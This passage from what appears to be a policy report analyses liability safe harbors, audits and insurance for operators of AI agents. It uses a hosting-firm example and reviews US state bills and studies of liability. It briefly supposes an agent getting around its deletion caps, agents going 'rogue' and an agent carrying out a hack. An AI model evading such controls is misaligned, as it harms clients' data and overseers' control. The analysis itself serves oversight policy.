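Haykel suggests another partial safe harbor, for developers, which would block claims by customers who chose to use a certified agent but not claims by strangers. This is reasonable when the customer knowingly bought an agent, but it would suit the hosting firm less well because its clients may not know that an agent handles their data.

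### What happens if the list is too short or too long

Suppose a safe harbor statute lists only deletion caps. The table shows the damages the hosting firm would expect to pay each year if it bought only the caps, assuming that without the safe harbor, courts would find it careless for not having human approval.

| Protection for a firm that has caps | Expected damages with caps alone | Does the firm also buy approval for $25,000? |
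|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | Yes |
| Full immunity or an affirmative defence | $0 | No |
| A presumption that clients overcome half the time | $20,000 | No |
| A $1 million cap on damages | $8,000 | No |

With any of these protections, the firm adopts only the caps, and expected harm is $40,000 a year instead of $10,000. The firm saves $25,000 and its clients lose $30,000. The weaker forms could avoid this if they protected the firm less. The firm would buy approval if clients overcame the presumption more than 62.5% of the time, or if the cap on damages were above about $3.1 million.

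A list that also requires round-the-clock watching has the opposite problem, because watching costs $120,000 a year and prevents $6,000 of harm. A firm that uses caps and approval has only $10,000 of expected harm left, so it would not pay $120,000 for protection even if it expected to lose every lawsuit. It would give up the safe harbor and rely on ordinary negligence law. A firm that greatly feared a ruinous verdict might pay anyway, wasting $114,000 a year.

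### Who writes the list, and how specific it should be

Legislatures rarely have the expertise to write a technical list, so they usually refer to one written by someone else. The first version of SB 813 would have let private certifiers write their own plans, which California's attorney general could approve or reject but not modify. By June 2026 the bill gave the job to a seven-member state commission. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that no seven people could know enough about healthcare, finance, transport and every other field involved.

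The interests of the people who write the list matter as well as their expertise. A developer would prefer a list that leaves most of the work to operators, while a large operator might favour precautions that its smaller competitors cannot afford. People whom agents could harm should therefore have a say, since developers and operators have little reason to ask that the list require human approval of agents' actions.

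A general list is easy to agree on but may miss the precaution that matters. NIST's 2024 generative AI profile suggests more than 200 actions, and a company could take most of them and still have no deletion caps. A specific list is easier to check, but it fits some businesses badly. If the hosting firm's data were worth $500,000 instead of $5 million, caps would cost $10,000 to prevent $6,000 of harm, and reasonable care would not require them.

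Some laws adjust the list of precautions to the size of the business. A 2025 Texas cybersecurity law asks less of companies with fewer than 20 employees than of those with 100. But headcount is a poor guide for AI agents, because a company of five people can run an agent that controls the data of thousands of clients. A better safe harbor would base its requirements on what the agent has permission to do and how much harm it could cause before anyone stopped it.

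The list also has to describe each precaution precisely enough to exclude useless versions. If it says only "human approval", the firm could qualify by paying $5,000 a year for a hurried reviewer who misses most wrong deletions, as Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Colorado's new law on automated decisions requires a reviewer to have training, relevant evidence and the authority to override the decision, and not to simply defer to the system, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A safe harbor could go further and require the operator to plant test requests and show that its reviewers catch most of them.

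### Who checks compliance

An operator can assess its own compliance and leave a court to check it after an accident. This is cheap, but the parties can spend years arguing over whether the operator followed the list. A certificate issued beforehand provides more certainty but depends on the certifier's reliability.

Haykel warns that private certifiers would need clients to survive, and so might compete by being lenient. The final version of SB 813 lets an auditor accept payment from the company it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result. This helps, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

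An experiment in Gujarat, India, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, suggests a better arrangement. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. A state could assign auditors to AI operators this way, if it could find enough of them. Business groups quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent".

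### How often the list should change

Ohio's cybersecurity law gives companies a year to comply with a revised version of the framework they follow. That is probably too long for AI agents, because at the recent pace the length of the tasks they can finish would grow about tenfold in that time. Haykel thinks advances in AI could make a safety measure obsolete within weeks or months, perhaps before the audit that approved it expires.

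However, a list that changes every month gives operators little certainty. One solution is to revise the list once a year but require new tests whenever the agent changes. If the hosting firm installed a new model or gave the agent access to more data, its certificate could lapse until the firm repeated its tests. The 2025 version of SB 813 similarly required certifiers to say which updates would need a new certificate.

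### What should forfeit protection

The 2025 version of SB 813 originally provided protection except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could not win a negligence suit against the company or the software's developer.

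An operator should lose protection at least when it knew that a listed precaution was not working, switched one off, or destroyed its logs. The hosting firm should not get protection for its deletion caps if its own tests showed that the agent could get around them.

But a rule based on knowledge gives operators a reason not to look for problems. The committee made this point about companies that use certified AI, which would be safer in court if they never examined its dangers. The list of precautions should therefore include regular testing. An operator that finds a problem should keep its protection for a short period while fixing it, provided it immediately suspends any dangerous permission.

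### What current laws offer operators

Most of the AI laws and bills that people describe as safe harbors would not help an operator defend a negligence claim.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Does it protect operators? |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio Data Protection Act | In force since 2018 | Yes, against tort claims over data breaches |
| Texas HB 149 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Yes, along with developers, but only when the attorney general sues |
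| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | No, and it does not protect developers either |
| California SB 813 | Signed on 9 September 2026 | No, but operators and developers can use an audit as evidence |
| RISE Act | Introduced in the US Senate in June 2025 | No, only developers |

Ohio's law is the closest to a safe harbor for operators. A company has an affirmative defence if it proves it maintained and followed a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The program must suit the company's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data. The defence covers claims that poor security led to a breach of personal information, so it might protect an operator whose agent's weak security let a thief copy customer records. It probably would not protect the hosting firm, because deleting data is different from letting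 someone steal it.

Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, substantial compliance with NIST's generative AI profile is a defence only if the defendant also discovered the violation itself through an internal review. A defendant that discovers a violation through testing or outside feedback can use the defence without following the NIST profile. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* likewise treats the defence as protection for self-discovered violations. DLA Piper (2025) describes it more broadly than the bill does, listing substantial compliance with the profile as a defence in itself.

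Rewarding companies for finding their own violations is a good idea, since ordinary liability can discourage them from looking. But the Texas law mostly prohibits intentional abuses, such as deploying AI to encourage suicide. An accidental deletion would not violate it, and if a client sued the hosting firm for negligence, the law would not give the firm a defence for following NIST's profile.

Colorado has moved away from safe harbors. Its 2024 AI law offered an affirmative defence to companies that followed a recognised risk framework, and IRMI notes that the company had to prove it qualified. The state repealed that law in May 2026, before it took effect. Under the replacement, SB 26-189, complying with the law "is not a defense" to breaking other laws. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible.

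The replacement law's start date is still somewhat uncertain. In a lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, a court barred the attorney general from enforcing the old law or its replacement until 14 days after it rules on the company's request for an injunction. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the compliance date for companies.

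Colorado's attorney general has also promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise does not bind future enforcement. Crenshaw is right that the promise gives companies little basis for planning, and a safe harbor for operators would need to be in the statute for the same reason.

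California's SB 813 lost its liability protections in stages. The March 2025 version gave developers, operators and users an affirmative defence if an approved private body had certified the AI. In April the bill's author agreed to replace this with a presumption of reasonable care for developers only. By January 2026 the presumption was gone too, and TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

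Under the final text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim. Courts already treat published standards in much the same way, so the law probably adds little protection. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, but the state has until 2028 to set the criteria for approving auditors.

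The federal RISE Act would protect developers from civil liability when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025) reports that a developer would first have to publish a model card and key design specifications. Haykel adds that the developer would lose protection for reckless or fraudulent conduct. The professionals would remain responsible for their own advice and decisions, so a medical practice that relied on an AI agent could bear losses that it might otherwise have shared with the developer. This would give the practice a stronger reason to supervise the agent, but supervision would not prevent losses from model flaws that the practice's checks could not reveal.

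### Whether the certainty is worth the cost

The best argument for a safe harbor is that it gives operators certainty. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, shares the common worry that verdicts come too late to guide other companies, and adds that jurors lack technical expertise. Fathom had an interest in the outcome because it hoped to become one of the bill's certifiers, but the problem is real. With a safe harbor for caps and approval, the hosting firm could safely skip the $3,000 check it would otherwise buy mainly to help it in court.

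A safe harbor can also make spending on supervision easier to justify. An engineer may struggle to persuade a manager to spend $25,000 to reduce a small risk, but could make a stronger case if the money would also protect the company from a $5 million claim. Insurers and customers could also ask for the certificate to see that the company had spent the money.

Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of lawyers who represent claimants, replied that courts can already take good standards into account. It argued that a company could cite its compliance as evidence of care, but that the victim should still be able to sue if the standards were poor. This is a strong argument against full immunity, but a less convincing answer to companies' need for certainty, because a company would still have to go through a trial to find out whether the standards were good enough.

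Supporters also hope a safe harbor would produce standards sooner, since companies would have a reason to help write them. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* cautions against deciding too early what rules should exist and who should certify compliance. Early standards would be most useful for well-understood precautions such as backups and spending caps. A standard for AI monitors would be harder to write because nobody yet knows which kinds work best.

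The main objections to a safe harbor are that companies would comply only on paper, that lists would become outdated and that some victims would receive nothing. Tests of actual performance and expiring certificates would reduce the first two problems. They would not help a client whose data an agent deleted despite every listed precaution, but that client would normally lose an ordinary negligence claim too. The safe harbor would add an injustice for clients of firms that take the listed precautions but are careless in other ways, because those clients could otherwise have won a negligence claim.

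Haykel suggests requiring companies to join a no-fault compensation fund in return for immunity. For the hosting firm, with caps and approval in place, a fair contribution would be about $10,000 a year. Without the safe harbor, if it had a 50% chance of losing in court, it would expect to pay only $5,000 a year in damages. So it would join only if that saved it at least $5,000 a year in legal costs and worry. A fund would compensate victims better, but fewer careful firms might want to join.

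Haykel also notes that the riskiest developers may ignore a voluntary scheme. The riskiest operators may do the same. A firm with almost no assets gains little from protection against damages it could never pay, so a safe harbor would have to accompany some other measure, such as compulsory insurance.

### Evidence from cybersecurity and medicine

The effect of Ohio's law on security spending is hard to measure because companies do not have to register or report that they follow a framework. Researchers cannot easily tell which companies adopted one because of the law.

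Many US states have a narrower safe harbor that rewards a single precaution by excusing a company from announcing a data breach if the data was encrypted. In a 2011 study of US hospitals, Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found no fall in publicised data losses when hospitals used encryption software, and losses from internal fraud and missing equipment increased. Staff may have become less careful because they thought encryption protected them, but hospitals that already had problems may also have been more likely to buy it. The study did not directly test the effect of the exemption, but it shows why a safe harbor should not reward one precaution in isolation.

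In the 1990s, Maine tried something closer to a safe harbor for supervision by giving doctors in four specialties an affirmative defense if they followed listed guidelines. Patients could not use the same guidelines to show that a doctor had been careless. Doctors hardly ever raised the defense, and state officials later found no measurable effect on claims, settlement costs or insurance premiums.

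Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed 266 malpractice claims in Oregon and estimated that a safe harbor for doctors who followed guidelines would have changed the outcome of only about 1% of them. They thought the rule might do more for patient safety, if it persuaded more doctors to follow the guidelines. AI operators could respond differently, because they have fewer established standards to follow and may value certainty more. But the medical evidence gives little reason to expect a safe harbor to greatly reduce litigation, so a legislature should choose the listed precautions mainly for the accidents they would prevent.

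## What has been measured about liability and spending on care

Nobody appears to have published a study that measures whether liability changes what companies spend on supervising AI agents. The closest evidence is an experiment on managers' intentions, which predates today's agents. Other evidence comes from laboratory games, hospitals, medical device makers and insurers.

These studies measure three different outcomes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. If fear of a lawsuit persuades the hosting firm to pay $25,000 a year for human approval, liability has increased spending on care. If fewer clients then lose data, liability has also prevented harm, but that isn't guaranteed, because a bored reviewer may approve everything. If the firm switches the agent off instead, there is less harm, but the firm loses the use of the agent.

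### Direct evidence from companies that use AI

Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised online survey of more than a thousand US managers, reported in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*. Some managers read about new or proposed rules on AI, while one group read a reminder that existing tort, labour and civil rights law already applied to it. According to the researchers' summary for Brookings, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, each of these texts made managers rate safety as more important and plan to use AI in fewer parts of their business.

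The reminder about existing law also led managers to put two to three percentage points more of a hypothetical AI budget into strategy, which otherwise got about 15%. Most of the increase came out of staff training and buying AI products. It is unclear whether this shift would improve supervision, because an employee who doesn't understand an agent's typical mistakes is a poor reviewer.

The managers were answering a survey and were not spending real money. The data is also old, since an earlier version of the study, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues), came out in 2019. Few of the managers could have had anything like a modern agent in mind.

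Broader research on how companies manage AI risks has much the same gap. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. They suggest that the prospect of regulation can help persuade companies to invest in managing these risks. But 106 of the studies used interviews and only two included controlled experiments, so the review provides little evidence of how much difference any legal rule makes.

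Business surveys mostly suggest that supervision is patchy. In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 technology and business leaders, 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for AI agents. EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports that 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting. We can't tell from these figures why supervision is weak. Managers may not expect lawsuits, or they may worry more about competitors than about being sued.

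Company accounts don't provide the missing data, because accounting rules don't require companies to report spending on agent supervision separately. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses a theoretical model to analyse how profit could lead companies to invest in safety, but it doesn't measure actual spending.

### Laboratory experiments on negligence and strict liability

Laboratory experiments can change the legal rule while keeping everything else the same. In *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990), players repeatedly chose how much to spend on making an accident less likely. Under negligence, they mostly chose the required level of care when it was close to the efficient one. Under strict liability, their spending was less stable and tended to fall too low in later rounds.

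In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013) had players act as firms whose accidents hurt third parties. The authorities could not see what a firm had invested in safety. Negligence and strict liability both increased investment compared with no liability, and they worked about equally well. Whether the firm could pay for all the harm made little difference. This doesn't refute the judgment-proof argument, because limited assets change a firm's best choice only within a certain range, as the hosting example showed.

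The law may also affect people in ways unrelated to money. In *Law and Norms*, an experiment by Bruno Deffains and colleagues, players gave more weight to other people's losses once a liability rule applied, even if the rule was too weak to deter them financially. The effect seemed stronger under strict liability. *Unpacking Negligence Liability* points out that a real negligence ruling also sets a standard and blames the defendant for breaking it, so an experiment that tests only the payment may miss part of the effect.

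These experiments are good evidence that people respond to liability rules, but much weaker evidence about companies, where the engineer who sets an agent's permissions rarely pays the damages. The players also knew the odds of an accident and what it would cost them, which few operators do.

### Spending on care: patients who cannot sue

The US military health system provides a natural experiment. Active-duty patients treated at military hospitals cannot sue for malpractice, but their relatives treated there can, and so can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared these groups and also used the closure of some military hospitals, which forced patients to get care elsewhere.

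*Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs* is an interview with researchers who found "suggestive evidence" that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital inpatients by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. They attribute much of the difference to fewer diagnostic tests.

Liability increased spending, but the extra spending apparently did little to improve safety. Serious errors are rare, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. These doctors also faced little financial pressure, because the government pays when a patient successfully sues over care at a military hospital. A company that pays its own damages might react more strongly.

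### Harm prevented: tort reform and childbirth

Currie and MacLeod (2008), in *First Do No Harm?*, studied millions of US births from 1989 to 2001, when many states changed their tort law. After some states capped damages for pain and suffering, caesarean sections and complications of labour both increased, which suggests that doctors had become less careful about when to operate.

Other states limited joint and several liability, so patients could no longer always collect all their damages from a wealthy hospital. Complications and caesareans fell after those reforms, probably because doctors had to bear more of the cost of their own mistakes. For AI agents, this suggests that how a court divides damages between a developer and an operator could matter as much as the total.

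In this study, liability seems to have reduced costly procedures, but in the military hospitals it increased spending. The results are compatible, because a doctor who fears a lawsuit may order more tests but perform fewer unnecessary operations. Similarly, an operator might respond to liability by removing an agent's permission to delete data, which costs almost nothing and so would barely show up in a study of spending.

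Studies disagree about whether liability reduces harm to patients. Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?*, found no association between bad birth outcomes and either malpractice premiums or tort reforms. Zabinski and Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, studied hospital patients more generally and found evidence that some non-fatal injuries became more common after states capped damages. On balance, liability probably prevents some medical harm, but the effect is small enough that whether researchers find it depends on what they measure.

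### Activity abandoned: suppliers of medical implants

Around 1990, jaw implants made by a small US company failed in large numbers, and the company went bankrupt. Patients then sued the much richer companies that had supplied its materials. Some large suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants, because the sales were tiny compared with the possible damages.

Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, used this episode to measure how an increase in suppliers' liability affects innovation. Innovation in implants fell sharply, while the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly. The suppliers could carry on with their other business, so the companies that depended on them bore most of the effect.

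Lawsuits against device makers themselves had a milder effect. Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that companies launched fewer new devices of the kind involved in the litigation, but patenting and launches of other devices did not slow. The lawsuits also appeared to make companies develop safer devices. The Cato Institute (2024) notes that two earlier studies linked higher liability risk to more research and patenting, so liability does not always discourage innovation.

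Publicity can have a similar effect to liability, which makes the two hard to separate. Galasso and Luo report in *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* that manufacturers put much more of their innovation into radiation safety after widely reported accidents with medical scanners. The coverage had also made doctors more aware of radiation, so manufacturers may have been responding to their customers' concerns as much as to the risk of lawsuits.

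*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders admitted deliberately slowing their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. Those fears include harm to the company itself, so the survey doesn't show how much of the slowdown comes from fear of being sued.

### How insurance reaches the people who supervise agents

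Liability can influence managers through the insurance policies many of them have to renew every year, even though most will never read a negligence ruling. An insurer that expects to pay for an AI agent's mistakes can refuse cover to companies without certain controls, charge them more, or exclude losses from AI altogether.

So far, insurers have mostly not done these things. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning it came from policies that did not mention AI. Premiums for those policies probably don't depend much on how well a company supervises its agents. The paper's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents and so benefits if existing cover looks inadequate.

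Insurance exclusions for AI are spreading. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W.R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own, and regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. The standard definition covers any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, so the exclusions could apply to a harmless chatbot as well as an agent that moves money.

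*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also appearing in professional liability policies and that most clients of insurance brokers haven't checked theirs. Erin Kenneally makes a similar point in an interview with Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. Her company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, so she has an interest too. An exclusion makes the operator bear the loss, which should encourage better supervision, but only if somebody at the company has noticed the exclusion.

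In Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Anat Lior, a law professor who advises an insurer, suggests that ordinary policies may eventually cover AI risks rather than exclude them. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes insurers reconsidering what counts as a hack now that an agent can carry one out.

### What the new policies require

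A few insurers sell policies written for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists cover of up to $25 million from Armilla and up to $50 million from AIUC. HSB, part of Munich Re, offers newer policies for small businesses, and Testudo, backed by Lloyd's of London, offers them for mid-sized companies. Trout and colleagues describe the current products as expensive, in short supply and often narrow.

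AIUC has the clearest link between cover and supervision. Its policy depends on an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, which requires specific technical safeguards and quarterly performance tests. For example, an agent that answers customers' questions needs filters that check whether its sources support its answers. This creates a conflict of interest, because AIUC may want customers to pass the audit so that it can sell them insurance. But it would also have to pay if a badly supervised agent caused a loss.

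Trout and colleagues suggest what other insurers should ask about agents:

- whether the agent only recommends actions or carries them out
- what it can access, and whether it has rate limits
- how people oversee it, including how often they override it
- whether the company keeps records of tests, incidents and near misses

Insurers could ask these questions, but there is no good survey of how many do. A negligence court would want to know much the same things.

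The start-up Harbor raised $10 million in October to monitor every agent a company runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This would let the insurer see directly how a company supervises its agents instead of relying on a questionnaire.

No public figures show how much a company saves on premiums by adding a checkpoint, so it is hard to tell whether premiums actually vary with oversight. AIUC said at its launch that its prices would reflect how safe an agent was (Fortune, 2025). *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes what would be a more direct method, setting premiums from records of an agent's behaviour.

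### Whether insurance makes operators careless

Critics of liability insurance usually object that it weakens deterrence through moral hazard. If the hosting firm had full insurance at a fixed premium, it would gain nothing financially from paying for deletion caps or human approval.

Insurers reply that they can restore the incentive by rewarding good supervision, and their best example comes from anaesthesia. In the 1980s, US anaesthetists and their insurers began analysing malpractice claims to find out what had gone wrong. Trout and colleagues report that doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Monitoring equipment and drugs also improved over this period, so insurance discounts can explain only part of the fall.

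Discounts of that size would give the hosting firm a reason to take some precautions but not others. The table assumes that the firm is fully insured and that its premium equals the expected harm before it adds each precaution.

| Added precaution | Yearly cost | Premium beforehand | Saving from a 15–25% discount | Would the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion caps | $10,000 | $100,000 | $15,000–$25,000 | Yes |
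| Human approval | $25,000 | $40,000 | $6,000–$10,000 | No |

The firm would buy approval only if the insurer cut the premium by more than 62.5%. The insurer could instead set a deductible, but it would have to be about $4.2 million of the $5 million, which would leave the firm with little insurance. Requiring approval as a condition of cover would be easier.

Insurance can improve supervision even at judgment-proof companies. A start-up may need insurance to win customers, and the insurer can require caps. This works only if the insurer checks that the caps exist, because companies often fill in insurance questionnaires wrongly. Competition can also lead insurers to ask for less. Nearly half of the underwriters in a Lloyd's survey thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, which looks optimistic compared with Deloitte's 21%.

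Insurers may also disagree about who should pay. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* predicts that operators will blame developers for an agent's mistakes and that developers will reply that the operator configured it badly. Good logs would help settle such disputes, so insurers have their own reason to require them.

### Which findings probably apply to AI agents

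The medical studies probably overstate how strongly operators currently respond to liability. American obstetricians knew they were quite likely to be sued at some point in their careers, but AI operators have seen few such suits. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which operators barely appear. A company that has never heard of a similar one being sued may treat the risk as close to zero, though one large verdict could quickly change that.

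Harm from agents may also be spread over so many people that nobody sues. The family of an injured baby has a good reason to sue, but if an agent overcharges 100,000 customers by $10 each, none of them would hire a lawyer on their own. Class actions can help if the claims are similar enough. In the laboratory, payment followed automatically from an accident, so the finding that both rules increase care applies mainly to harm that somebody will sue over.

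The wasteful effects of liability seem more likely to carry over to AI agents. Doctors who were unsure what a court would expect had a reason to order tests that made them look careful, even if the tests did little for the patient. Operators of AI agents have less settled practice to follow than doctors, and the technology changes every few months. They may well adopt precautions that look good in court, such as approval prompts that nobody reads properly. Spending rose by about 5% in military hospitals, but there is no reason to expect the same increase among operators.

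The implant study is most relevant to developers because, like a polymer supplier, a developer sells a general product to many industries and may earn little from the riskiest one. If courts made developers pay for every mistake by a medical agent, some might stop selling to hospitals but continue selling to everyone else. They are much less likely to abandon software development, which already accounts for most of the work agents do and earns developers too much to give up.

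Insurance exclusions could eventually provide better evidence of how liability affects spending on care. State regulators have not approved every exclusion form, so similar companies in different states may bear different shares of the losses their agents cause. Researchers could compare what these companies spend on supervision before and after an exclusion takes effect, provided the companies share their figures and know they have lost coverage.
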